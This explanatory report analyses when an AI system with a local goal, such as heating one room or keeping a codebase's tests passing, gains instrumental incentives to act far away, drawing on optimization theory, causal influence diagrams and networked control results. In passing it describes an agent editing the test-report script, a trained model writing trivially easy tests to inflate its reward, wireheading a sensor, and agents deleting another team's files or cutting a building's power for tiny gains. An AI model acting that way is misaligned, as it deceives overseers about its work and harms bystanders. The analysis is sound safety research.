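# Local goals and distant influence: when an AI system with a small target has reason to act far away

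## What a local goal is, and what can disturb it

A local goal is a goal whose success depends on the state of one small part of the world. Someone might ask an AI system to keep a single room at 21 °C, or to keep a single program's source code passing all its tests. Such goals interest AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, because much of their worry is about goals with no natural limit. The usual example is a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. Every further paperclip, anywhere, counts as an improvement, so the machine always has a reason to use more of the world.

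An obvious way to limit how far an AI system's influence reaches is to give it small goals. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the research problem as building an AI that can "paint all cars pink" without turning everything it could ever affect into pink cars.

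But a small goal can depend on things outside its target. The room loses heat through its walls and draws electricity from a power station, and the codebase uses libraries that strangers maintain. Whether the goal about the room gives the system a reason to act on the power station depends on what can go wrong with the room, where the problem comes from, and what the system could do about it.

This report uses two examples throughout, a room and a codebase. The room has an electric heater, a temperature sensor, a window and a controller. A simple controller can only switch the heater on and off, but a more capable one can also send messages, spend money and operate other machines. The codebase is on a rented server, where an AI agent edits files, runs the tests and can access the internet.

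### Falling back to 21 °C

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines goal pursuit in a way that doesn't require guessing at anything's intentions. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of states from any starting point in a larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint counts both the thing doing the work and the thing it works on as part of the system, so in the first example the system is the room, heater, sensor and controller together.

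The target set is the small set of states that count as success. For the room, it might contain every state in which the air is between 20.5 and 21.5 °C, wherever the furniture stands. The target region is the part of the world whose state determines success, which here is the air in the room.

The basin of attraction is the larger set of all starting states from which the system still ends up in its target set. A room at 5 °C with a working heater is in the basin. In January, a room at 20 °C with a severed heater cable is outside it, although its temperature is much closer to the target.

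A perturbation is a change, from inside or outside the system, that affects it while it is moving toward its target or holding it. For example, a heating element might burn out, or a child might open the window. Flint's simplest illustration is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through the run, the program still arrives at 1.41421. The codebase can recover in a similar way if a developer breaks a function at night and the agent repairs it by morning.

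These cases differ from merely staying put because the system recovers after being disturbed. Flint discusses Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does nothing to bring back a drop that has got out. Thick insulation similarly keeps a room warm, but once a draught has cooled the room, the insulation helps it stay cold.

For Flint, a system's robustness depends on how many kinds of perturbation it can absorb and how large they can be. Adding a capable machine helps the system recover from some perturbations but exposes it to others. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. A robot could lift the ball over the barrier, but a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Similarly, the room's controller allows recovery from an open window, but its software can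 crash and someone can turn its setting down to 12. If the controller runs in a data centre two countries away, a flood there leaves the room cold.

A reviewer whose comments appear beneath Flint's essay objected that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because the tendency towards the target must continue as long as a change leaves the system inside its basin. This seems right, so a disturbance defeats the goal only if it carries the system out of the basin, though a smaller one may still cause some hours of cold. The reviewer also complained that the definition leaves out learning, the ability to steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one you are in. This gap is more serious, because a thermostat and a highly capable AI agent can both form part of an optimizing system with the same target set, yet the agent could do far more about a power station. According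 to the research wiki page *Defining optimization*, agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

### The closed chamber and its night visitor

Flint defines an optimizing system as physically closed, and some of the main examples are sealed. In one, a team builds a house inside a closed chamber that also contains their food, sleeping quarters, lighting, power source, materials and blueprint. In another, a tree grows in a closed region 100 m on each side, with soil at the bottom and air on top. Everything the process needs is already inside, so the question of influencing distant places cannot come up.

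To show that the system in the house example recovers, Flint imagines somebody "dropping in at night" and removing some walls, even though the chamber is completely closed. This is harmless for Flint's purpose, because how the disturbance came about doesn't matter to the example. The framework specifies a perturbation's kind and size, but not where it came from.

The builders put the walls back in the morning, but suppose the visitor returned every night. The builders could keep repairing the walls, lock the door, or find out where the visitor lives and stop them there. All three satisfy the definition, since the house gets built each time. But the differences matter to anyone worried about what an AI system might do outside its room, and we can't tell from the definition alone whether a more robust system is one that repairs faster or one that expands its reach.

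Another problem with a sealed chamber is that it runs down. By the second law of thermodynamics, its power source empties, its materials decay, and it ends up holding a uniform gas, so strictly speaking nothing is an optimizing system forever. Flint is not very worried by this, and notes that people say a thermostat keeps a house within a temperature range without adding a caveat about the heat death of the universe. Still, the essay offers two solutions. One is to analyse the system on the assumption that it has an external power source. The other is to set a finite time horizon T and ask only whether the system tends towards its target until then.

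The first repair brings distant events back into the analysis, because electricity arrives by cable and a failure at the far end soon causes a failure in the room. Making the analysis conditional on the supply simply assumes that power cuts don't happen. An analysis of a thermostat can reasonably ignore the heat death of the universe, but it should account for power cuts because one can happen this week.

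If its time horizon is short enough, the system can meet its goal using only what is in the room. If the room loses heat at an average of 500 watts, replacing that heat over a ten-hour night takes 5 kilowatt-hours, which a battery in the corner can supply. Over a year it takes about 4,380 kilowatt-hours, which realistically requires a connection to something outside the room.

### How far away one has to look

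The goal itself may cover more or less of the world, whatever its supply lines look like. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Locality of goals*, proposed a way to measure this. Draw a ball centred on the system and let it grow until its contents suffice to check whether the goal has succeeded. The locality of the goal is inversely proportional to the radius of the smallest such ball:

locality ∝ 1 / (smallest radius that suffices to check the goal)

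Shimi gives three examples. The goal "My sensor reaches the number 23" needs a ball hardly bigger than the system and is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping a room at 23 °C needs a ball that contains the room. Ensuring that nobody in the world dies of cancer needs a ball that contains the whole Earth.

The first two sound nearly the same but can lead to very different behavior. A system whose goal is the sensor reading can succeed by warming the sensor with a candle instead of warming the room, a kind of shortcut that researchers call wireheading. Shimi takes the contrast from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that a simple thermostat, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the device ties it to heat. Similarly, in the codebase, an agent whose goal is a report of passing tests could edit the script that prints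 the report. From here on, the room goal concerns the air and the codebase goal concerns what the code does when the tests run.

Distance in time also counts if the model of the world includes time. Shimi distinguishes how far ahead one must look from how long the goal lasts. The example is a goal of eating an ice cream within four hours before or after every moment. That goal never ends, but checking it at any moment takes a window of only eight hours. Keeping a room at 21 °C indefinitely is similar, because each check takes a single thermometer reading but there is always another check to come. A goal of maintaining a state, rather than bringing it about once, is called a maintenance goal.

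One reader raised several objections beneath Shimi's post, two of which matter here. The first is that a goal like "Keep this room above 23 degrees" stops being very local if someone carries the room across the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a separate galaxy. Something similar could happen to almost any goal about the environment, so the worst-case radius has no limit, and the commenter suspected that the measure would only sort goals into two crude classes. This objection seems answerable if we measure the radius in the world as it stands and treat moving the room as a large perturbation.

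The second objection is more serious. The ball's radius mixes distance from the system with the size of the region that matters, so a goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same value as a goal about the entire galaxy. Shimi had already considered letting the ball sit anywhere and adding its distance from the system to its radius, but this gives similar values to the original, so it still doesn't separate the two goals. The commenter suggested covering the relevant places with several small balls and adding up their radii.

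The codebase example has this difficulty. If the agent runs on a machine in Ireland and the files are on a server in Oregon, the smallest ball centered on the agent that contains the files has a radius of more than 7,000 km and takes in most of Europe and North America, although the target region is only part of one disk. The size of the target region is a better guide to what a small goal can lead to than its distance from the agent, which depends mostly on where people put their servers.

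### Where threats start, and where acting helps

A system's reach here means the set of places where acting would raise its chance of meeting its goal. A small target region doesn't determine the system's reach or where threats to the goal begin. The target region, the reach and the origin of a threat can coincide, but often they don't.

| Event | Target region | Where the threat starts | Where acting would help |
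|---|---|---|---|
| A child opens the window | The room | The room | The room |
| A storm brings down a power line 40 km away | The room | 40 km away | At the line (a sturdier pylon) and in the room (a battery) |
| A cold front forms over the Atlantic | The room | The Atlantic | The room only |
| A volunteer deletes a library that the code needs | The codebase | The volunteer's account | At the public library archive and in the codebase (a saved copy) |

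A distant threat does not always give the controller a reason to act far away. The cold front starts over the ocean, but nothing the controller could do there would change it, so the ocean lies outside the reach. A distant place can also give the controller a reason to act without posing a threat. A warehouse full of spare heaters threatens nobody's room, but obtaining a heater from it would improve the controller's chances of meeting its target.

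Whether a goal is local doesn't determine how far the system can reach, which depends on what the system can do. If an agent that can hire contractors replaces the simple controller, the target region stays the same, but the power line 40 km away comes within reach. The agent then has an instrumental incentive to affect the power line, meaning a reason to affect it only because doing so helps the goal. It may never act on that incentive, since a battery in the corner might do the same job for less money.

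### Indifference is not protection

It is tempting to assume that a goal confined to one room leaves everything else safe. Write *r* for the state of the target region and *w* for the state of the rest of the world. A local goal assigns a score that depends on *r* alone:

U(*r*, *w*) = U(*r*)

The score stays the same whatever happens in *w*, as long as *r* stays the same. Because of this indifference, the goal gives no reason either to damage the neighbouring flat for its own sake or to spare it.

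In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. They argued more generally that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment might cause major disruption to the rest to gain "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

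An agent whose goal is to keep a room at 21 °C might have two plans. The first succeeds with probability 0.990. The second succeeds with probability 0.991 but draws so much current that the rest of the building loses power. The second plan has the higher expected score, and this would still be true if the whole street lost power. The argument assumes that the agent takes every gain in expected score, however slight, and that its objective includes nothing else. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of success could pick either one, because its goal gives it no reason to prefer the plan that leaves the power on.

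Arbital makes the same point about time, using the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as an example. The broomstick has to fill a cauldron before 1 pm, and it gets full marks if the cauldron is at least 90% full. The goal is limited in space and time, but even a broomstick that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success could destroy the world after 1 pm without losing marks. This is a weaker worry than the vase, because the broomstick would gain nothing by destroying the world, whereas the vase was in the way.

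A coding agent whose only goal is to pass tests could have reason to delete another team's data. Suppose the tests need disk space to run, but the server's disk is full and another team's files take up half of it. If the agent has permission to delete those files, its goal gives it no reason to keep them.

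## How distant events come to matter to a local goal

The coding agent has reason to delete another team's files because the files affect the available disk space, which affects the tests. Anything distant that matters to a local goal does so through a causal chain like this one, so drawing these chains is a good way to find out what the system has reason to affect.

### Decisions, chance and scores

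A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes with arrows between them. A decision node stands for a choice the system makes, such as how hard to run the heater. A chance node stands for any other fact about the world, such as the temperature outdoors. A utility node stands for the score. An arrow from the heater to the air temperature means that the heater directly affects the temperature. An arrow into a decision node instead means that the system knows the fact at the arrow's start when it makes its choice. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

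Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define when a system has an instrumental incentive to control something. Take a diagram with one decision and some node X. The system has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some alternative decision *d*. Here *o* is what the system observes before it chooses, U is its score under the optimal policy, and U(X_d) is the score when the alternative decision takes effect only through X. In words, if the system could choose how to influence X separately from everything else it influences, would that choice make any difference to the score?

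They then proved a test that needs only the drawing. A control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forwards, runs from the decision through X to the utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

Without such a path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. If there is a path, some probabilities would create an incentive, but the real ones may not. For example, a power station affects a heater, but if a battery covers every possible power cut, changing the power station would not help heat the room.

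One example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts to a user to get clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change them. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system has no control incentive there because its posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them. Everitt and colleagues say that such a node has "value of control", meaning the system would benefit from setting it if it could.

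The definition also leaves out side effects. Even if every optimal policy dims the neighbour's lights, the system has no control incentive on them unless they affect the room.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strengths of different incentives. Whoever draws the diagram must also know beforehand what causes what. The results are restricted to one decision, but that decision can be the choice of an entire policy.

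### Drawing the room and the codebase

In the room, the main path runs from the controller's command to the heater, then to the air temperature, then to the score. Other arrows join this path. The power grid affects the heater, and the landlord can switch off the heating circuit. The weather affects the air temperature through the walls and the grid through storms that bring down lines. If the controller receives a weather forecast, an arrow also runs from the forecast to the decision.

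With the simple controller, only the heater and the air in this drawing lie on a path from the decision to the score. The controller can use a forecast to warm the room before a cold night, but this doesn't change the weather. The more capable controller can write to the landlord and pay for a sturdier pylon, which adds arrows from the decision to the landlord and to the grid. Both now lie on a path from the decision to the score, but the weather still doesn't.

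Along the main path in the codebase, the agent's edits change the code, the code affects the test results, and the results affect the score. The test results also depend on libraries, which volunteers maintain, and on the hosting service, whose servers run the tests. Managers affect the hosting service by paying its bills, and they can affect the code by ordering a rewrite or cancelling the project.

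| Node | How it affects the goal | System with limited access | System that can send messages and spend money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Warms the air | Can affect | Can affect |
| Power grid | Supplies the heater | Can only observe | Can affect |
| Weather | Cools the room, damages the grid | Can only observe | Can only observe |
| Landlord | Can switch off the heating | Can only observe | Can affect |
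| Public libraries | The code runs them | Can only observe | Can affect, by proposing changes |
| Hosting service | Runs the tests | Can only observe | Can affect, by buying a larger server |
| Maintainers | Change or delete the libraries | Can only observe | Can affect |
| Managers | Pay for the server, direct the project | Can only observe | Can affect |

The two columns differ only in the arrows out of the decision. The size of the target region has little effect on how many outside influences it has. A warehouse a hundred times larger than the room, with its own generator and a single keyholder, might have fewer than the room does, while a two-line program that uses one public library may depend on dozens of strangers.

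So causal paths set the outer limit of a system's reach, but for a capable agent this limit is very loose. Someone who can send messages can affect almost anyone, and almost anyone can affect a power grid by some indirect route, so a complete causal diagram for such an agent would have paths through nearly everything. To tell which distant events matter to the goal, we also have to know how long each influence takes to arrive and how strong it is by then.

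### What can arrive in time

The horizon of a goal is the length of time over which the goal counts. The diagram can show this with a separate copy of every node for each hour, arrows that run only forwards in time, and utility nodes attached only to the hours that count. An influence that reaches the room after the last of these hours does not affect the score.

Suppose the system needs *j* hours to affect some distant place, and the effect then needs *k* hours to reach the target region. For a goal with a horizon of *h* hours, the place can lie within reach only if

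*j* + *k* ≤ *h*

A system whose goal is to keep the room at 21 °C tonight has no reason to replace a pylon if the work takes six months, though it might if the goal covered the coming year. Messaging the landlord could help tonight, because it could get the heating restored within an hour. The time limit also excludes slow threats, such as a plan to demolish the building next spring, because they can't make the room cold tonight.

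But a short horizon excludes only slow paths, and a path can cover a long distance quickly. Light in an optical fibre travels the 7,000 km between Ireland and Oregon in about 35 milliseconds. An agent with an hour to make its tests pass therefore has time to contact nearly any server on Earth, although it may not have time to get an answer from a volunteer who reads email once a week.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the control incentive criterion to the horizon of a system's training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole task, so it has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The researchers instead trained a system on its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful each action looked for the future. When such a system acts, it has a control incentive only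 on the current state, reward and rating.

One of their experiments closely resembles the codebase example. A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on separate, good-quality tests. The model with the short training horizon earned less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. The shorter horizon removed the incentive, present in ordinary training, to write tests that would increase the model's later reward for code.

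This only limits what the training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the system can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and that a trained model may pursue goals its training never directly encouraged.

### How much of an influence survives the journey

Imagine a row of rooms in which each room takes on half of any temperature change in the room before it. If the room at the far end cools by 10 °C, the next one cools by 5 °C, the one after that by 2.5 °C, and so on. After ten links the remaining fraction is

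(1/2)^10 = 1/1024

which is just under 0.1%. The room ten doors away cools by about 0.01 °C. In a building like this, the controller would have very little to gain from a heater at the far end.

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*. Their model is a network of agents, such as a city's traffic lights. Each agent has its own state, and its next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its immediate neighbours. Each agent follows a localized policy, which chooses an action based only on that agent's state. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

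Let Q be the total discounted reward that one agent can expect, given the starting state and first action of every agent in the network. The network has the exponential decay property if changing everything more than κ links away, all at once, changes Q by no more than

*c* ρ^(κ+1)

for some constant *c* and some ρ below 1. The paper shows that this always holds with ρ = γ, provided no reward exceeds some maximum *r*. The reason is simple. A change more than κ links away needs at least κ + 1 steps to arrive. By then, all the rewards it could still affect add up to at most *r* γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ).

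With γ = 0.5, changing everything ten or more links away alters the total by less than 0.1% of its maximum, the same figure as for the row of rooms. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 is extremely impatient. With γ = 0.99, changes ten or more links away can alter the total by at most about 90% of its maximum, and that limit doesn't fall below 0.1% until 688 links. Hardly any real network has two points that far apart. This guarantee works like a soft horizon, because the effects of distant events take a long time to arrive and the agent gives little weight to the distant future. The effects don't have to weaken on the way. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, derive a similar baseline for continuous quantities, such as temperature, from the finite speed at which changes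 spread.

Influence fades faster if each agent's state soon stops depending on its starting state. For example, in a room with a working heater, the temperature a few hours after someone shuts the window hardly depends on how long the window was open.

Someone who wants a room at 21 °C indefinitely may care about next year as much as tonight, in which case there is no discounting to rely on. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*. They found that the decay property no longer holds in general, but proved that it does if interactions are weak enough. To measure this for each agent, they add up the largest shifts that each neighbour's current state could cause in the probabilities for the agent's next state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and include the corresponding figure for the agent's own current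 state and action. If the sum for every agent is at most some ρ below 1, influence decays by a factor of ρ per link.

This puts the halving example in some doubt. If each agent has one influential neighbour, with a strength of 0.5, and its own state and action contribute nothing, then ρ is 0.5 and the example works. If its own state and action contribute 0.3, the sum is 0.8, and ten links are only guaranteed to reduce the influence to about 11%. With two neighbours of strength 0.5, the sum reaches 1 and the influence is no longer guaranteed to fade. It might still do so, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But to conclude that distant places don't matter, one has to know how many links there are as well as that the influence halves at each one.

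Later work on networked learning keeps these conditions. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) uses the discounted version, and *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) uses the undiscounted version, including the limit on interaction strength.

### Heaters along a bar

Control theorists reached a related result earlier, for distances in physical space. In *Distributed Control of Spatially Invariant Systems*, Bamieh, Paganini and Dahleh (2002) studied systems that obey the same laws at every point. Their simplest example is an infinitely long metal bar with a heat source at every point. The controller has to keep the temperature error small without using too much effort, so it minimizes the sum of the squared errors and the squared effort.

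The best control at each point is a weighted sum of the temperature errors along the whole bar. The weights, or gains, fall off exponentially with distance. If the bar conducts heat with diffusion coefficient *c*, and *q* is the importance of temperature errors relative to effort, then the gains at distance *x* shrink at least as fast as e^(−β*x*) for any β below

√(√*q* / 2*c*)

Distant points matter more when heat spreads easily. A low penalty on control makes them matter less, but the effect grows slowly, since *q* has to rise sixteenfold to double the rate of decay. The paper suggests a broader trade-off in which weak actuators need information from farther away.

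The gain a heater applies to a cold spot three metres away also measures how hard that heater should work when the cold spot appears. So the result covers distant action as well as distant information. In both cases, nearly all the useful information and action is close by.

The most important assumption about the room is that every point has its own heater. Heat is therefore always available nearby, and there is little reason to seek it from far away. A power cut breaks this assumption because the heater in the room stops working, and the nearest place where action would restore power may be 40 km away.

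Two papers from 2026 extend the result, and one complicates it. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Response Decay for Near-Optimal Distributed LQR via System Level Synthesis*, consider a finite network under one central controller that can act anywhere. They prove that the best response at a node *d* links from a disturbance, *t* steps after it happens, is at most

C ρ^(*t* + *a* · max(0, *d* − *vt*))

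where C, *a* and *v* are positive constants and ρ is below 1. The response shrinks as time passes, and it shrinks further at nodes that lie beyond the distance *vt*, which grows by *v* links per step. This bears directly on local goals, because the controller is free to use distant machines at once and the best plan hardly uses them. The network must be linear, each node may interact only with nodes nearby, and the controller must be able to stabilise the network equally well however large it grows. *Decaying Sensitivity of the Zero Solution* (2026) finds exponential decay with distance in some nonlinear problems too, provided that the controller can bring the system to rest exponentially fast.

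Ballotta, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Communication Delays in the Optimal Control* that when measurements arrive late, the best gains become smaller and vary less with distance. Control works less well everywhere, and distant measurements matter more relative to nearby ones. They also warn that ignoring distant measurements too aggressively can make a system unstable, even though each carries little weight.

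### Links that pass everything on

All these results need influence to travel through neighbours, and most need it to weaken or die out along the way. Epidemics and cascading power failures are the standard counterexamples. Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, simulated an infection on 500 random networks of 500 nodes each. At every step, an infected node had a 10% chance of infecting each healthy neighbour and a 50% chance of recovering.

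Multiplying 10% by itself ten times gives one in ten billion, so one might expect the infection to stay close to home. But an infected node stays infected for two steps on average and tries to infect all its neighbours at each step. With more than about five neighbours, it infects more than one other node before it recovers. In the paper's approximate model, a small outbreak dies out when a number called the spectral radius is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Here the spectral radius is

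0.5 + 0.1 λ

where λ is roughly the average number of neighbours in random networks like these. In the simulations, infections became larger and travelled farther as this number rose. The starting point mattered as well. Infections that began at one of the ten most central nodes spread much farther than those that began at one of the ten least central. The researchers kept the first node infected throughout, which probably makes the spread look worse than it would be after a single brief disturbance.

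The assumptions fail more simply in computer networks, because data doesn't degrade when a computer copies it. If every package in a chain of dependencies needs the next one to install, losing a library ten steps down breaks the codebase as completely as losing a direct dependency. The influence remaining after ten links is 1^10, or 100%. The number of links also matters little on the internet, where an agent can usually contact a server directly instead of passing a message from neighbour to neighbour.

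Chains of command behave similarly, at least downwards. An executive's decision to close a product can pass through six layers of management and still end the project that owns the codebase. Requests going up the chain probably weaken, since each manager can ignore or soften them. If so, the executive can threaten the agent's goal much more than the agent can influence the executive through an ordinary request. The agent could bypass the managers by writing to the executive directly.

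A single shared supplier causes a different problem, because it can put every system close to every other, even if influence weakens with each link. If one hosting company serves ten thousand codebases, any two of them are two links apart. A fault at the company reaches all of them, including any backup the agent has placed on another of the company's servers. In the simulations, infections also spread farthest from this kind of central node.

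Even where influence fades, it doesn't fall to zero. In the halving example, the room ten doors away contributed 0.01 °C, and losing that much would take a room at 20.505 °C out of its target set. The agent that blacked out its building gained only 0.1 percentage points in its chance of success, and ten halvings leave almost 0.1% of the original influence. The controllers in the control theory papers ignore distant heaters because the penalty for the effort of running them exceeds the tiny benefit. An agent whose score includes no such penalty would still have a reason to use them.

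## Absorbing outside disturbances without acting outside

A controller has little reason to use distant heaters if it can fix every problem from inside the room, and often it can. A cold front that forms over the Atlantic cools the room only by drawing heat out through the walls and window. A heater in the room can replace that heat, whatever caused the loss. This is the strongest reason to expect a system with a small goal to act only locally.

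Anything outside the target region has to cross a boundary to affect it. The room's boundary is its walls, door, window and electricity cable. The codebase's boundary includes the libraries it loads, the server it runs on and every account with permission to edit it. If the system can block or correct whatever crosses the boundary, it doesn't need to change anything outside.

### Correcting an error without knowing its cause

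Feedback means measuring a result, comparing it with the target and acting on the difference. In one of its simplest forms, the controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the error:

power = gain × (21 °C − measured temperature)

The power can't go below zero or above the heater's maximum. With a gain of 4,000 watts per degree, the heater runs at 1 kW when the air is at 20.75 °C, whether a child has opened the window or the neighbours have turned off their heating. The formula has no term for windows or neighbours, and the controller needs no model of them. Its designer did need to know things such as how powerful a heater the room requires.

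*Internal Model Based Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2016) describes controllers that treat everything unknown, inside or outside the machine, as one "total disturbance". They estimate its size and cancel it without working out where any of it came from. If the total disturbance or its rate of change is bounded, the estimation error is bounded too, and the designer can make that bound as small as desired. The paper also shows that when the controller has a model of part of the disturbance, its error in estimating that part shrinks to zero, while the error for the rest only stays small.

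A well-known theorem seems to conflict with this, but it doesn't apply to a thermostat that lets the temperature vary by half a degree. In 1970, Conant and Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share the same structure. They concluded that making a model is necessary. The thermostat isn't as successful as possible, and even a model of how the room responds to heat wouldn't have to include the Atlantic. A controller that needed a weather forecast could still use it without acting outside the room.

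Feedback has weaknesses. The controller can respond to a draught only after the air has begun to cool, so every draught causes some error. This is harmless in a room whose target range is one degree wide. A faulty sensor is a worse problem. If it reads 5 °C too high, the controller will keep the reading near 21 °C while the room stays near 16 °C.

### What a two-kilowatt heater can hold

Before engineers can guarantee that a controller will succeed, they have to specify the disturbances it will face. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the usual problem as keeping a system inside a safe region forever, using only the available controls, despite any disturbance from a bounded set, meaning that the disturbances have some maximum size.

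A set of states is robust control invariant if some controller can keep the system in the set forever, from any starting point in it and against every disturbance in a stated class. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses a version in which the controller can observe the system's current state but not the disturbance, so even this strict guarantee doesn't require knowing where a disturbance came from.

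Suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater can supply 2 kW. The air temperature T then follows

C × (rate of change of T) = P − 100 × (T − T_out)

where P is the heater's power in watts, T_out is the outdoor temperature, and C is the heat capacity of the air, walls and furniture, here 10 megajoules per degree. When the temperature is steady, the two terms on the right cancel. At full power the heater can therefore maintain a difference of 2,000 / 100 = 20 degrees, which holds the room at 21 °C as long as it is at least 1 °C outside.

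Checking the edges of the target set is enough to show whether the whole set is invariant. At 20.5 °C, full power must stop the room from cooling further, which requires an outdoor temperature of at least 0.5 °C. At 21.5 °C, switching the heater off must stop the room from warming further, which requires an outdoor temperature of at most 21.5 °C. The target set is therefore robustly invariant for outdoor temperatures from 0.5 to 21.5 °C. If it stays 30 °C outside, the room will eventually warm past 21.5 °C even with the heater off.

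If insulation halves the heat loss to 50 watts per degree, the same heater can maintain a difference of 40 degrees, so the room stays at 21 °C unless the outside temperature falls below −19 °C. The upper limit doesn't change, because summer heat still gets in, only more slowly.

A power cut sets P to zero, and the room then drifts towards the outdoor temperature. After *t* seconds the drop is

(21 − T_out) × (1 − e^(−100*t* / C))

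When it is 1 °C outside, the uninsulated room leaves the target set 42 minutes into a six-hour cut and cools by about 4 degrees by the end. Recovery takes far longer than the cut because the heater can only just hold 21 °C in this weather, so it has almost no power left to rewarm the room.

| With 1 °C outside | Before insulation | After insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed to hold 21 °C | 2 kW | 1 kW |
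| Temperature drop in a six-hour power cut | 3.9 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Time to return to 20.5 °C afterwards | 57 hours | 4 hours |
| Battery needed for a one-day power cut | 48 kWh | 24 kWh |

Running the 2 kW heater at full load for 24 hours takes 48 kWh, about the capacity of a small electric car's battery. With a battery that size, a one-day failure of a power line 40 km away no longer affects the room, and no one has to modify the line.

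Trodden and colleagues studied the opposite question of how large disturbances must be before no controller can succeed. Their method starts with the whole target set and finds the states from which the system can stay in it for one step, then two steps, and so on. Each of these sets lies inside the one before. If one of them is empty, the target set contains no robust invariant set, and every controller will fail against some disturbance in the class.

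At −10 °C outside, the uninsulated room drifts towards 10 °C even with the heater at full power. If it starts at 21.5 °C, the warmest temperature allowed, it falls below the 20.5 °C minimum in about two and a half hours. No allowed starting temperature can keep the room within its limits for three one-hour steps, so better software for the controller wouldn't help.

For some kinds of system, Trodden and colleagues found formulas for a disturbance size large enough that no controller can keep the system in its target set. If a system moves away from its target when left alone, as a balanced broomstick does, this size depends mainly on how fast it moves away. If the system settles by itself, as the room does, the shapes and sizes of the target set and the set of available controls matter more.

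### Keeping a codebase the same when its libraries change

In the room, the controller can detect small errors before large ones arrive, but code often breaks without warning. If a volunteer renames one function in a library, a codebase that passed every test can suddenly fail most of them. The agent can still use feedback to repair the code afterwards, but blocking such changes at the boundary works better.

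Programmers already have ways to absorb outside changes. They can pin each library by recording the exact version the code uses, so that a new release changes nothing until someone edits the record. Pinning doesn't help if the volunteer deletes the old version, but keeping a local copy does. When the agent wants a newer version, it can install it in a separate copy of the codebase, where any failures are outside the target region. It can then test the functions that the code calls and accept the update only if the tests pass.

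Unlike a battery, a saved library doesn't run down with use, so one copy protects against every future deletion. Five hundred libraries of 2 megabytes each fit in one gigabyte. Local defence therefore takes unusually few resources for code.

This approach has drawbacks, though. A pinned library stops receiving security fixes, so an attacker may find it easier to break into the server and damage the code. Some tests also call a live service that the agent can't copy, such as a bank's payment system. The agent can record the service's replies and play them back during the tests, but the tests will then keep passing even after the real service changes. An agent whose goal concerns only the tests has no reason to care about this, although the software's users probably would.

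If the hosting company closes the account, the code and all the local copies disappear. Keeping a copy on another company's server would solve this and require only a very small action outside the target region.

### How many responses a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety sets a limit on what any regulator can do with a given set of responses. Variety here means the number of different possibilities.

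Imagine a controller that can heat the room, do nothing or cool it. The table gives the resulting temperature in three kinds of weather.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 21 °C | 18 °C | 15 °C |
| Mild | 24 °C | 21 °C | 18 °C |
| Hot | 27 °C | 24 °C | 21 °C |

With all three responses, the controller can always get 21 °C. Without cooling, the best it can do in hot weather is 24 °C, so it can't avoid at least two outcomes. If it can only heat, there are three outcomes, one for each kind of weather. In general, if no column contains the same outcome twice, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

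In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn give the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of responses. K is buffering, which is anything that reduces the variety of disturbances before the regulator has to respond, such as insulation or pinned libraries. Giving a heater the ability to cool increases V(R). More buffering and a wider range of responses can both make outcomes more uniform without any action outside the boundary.

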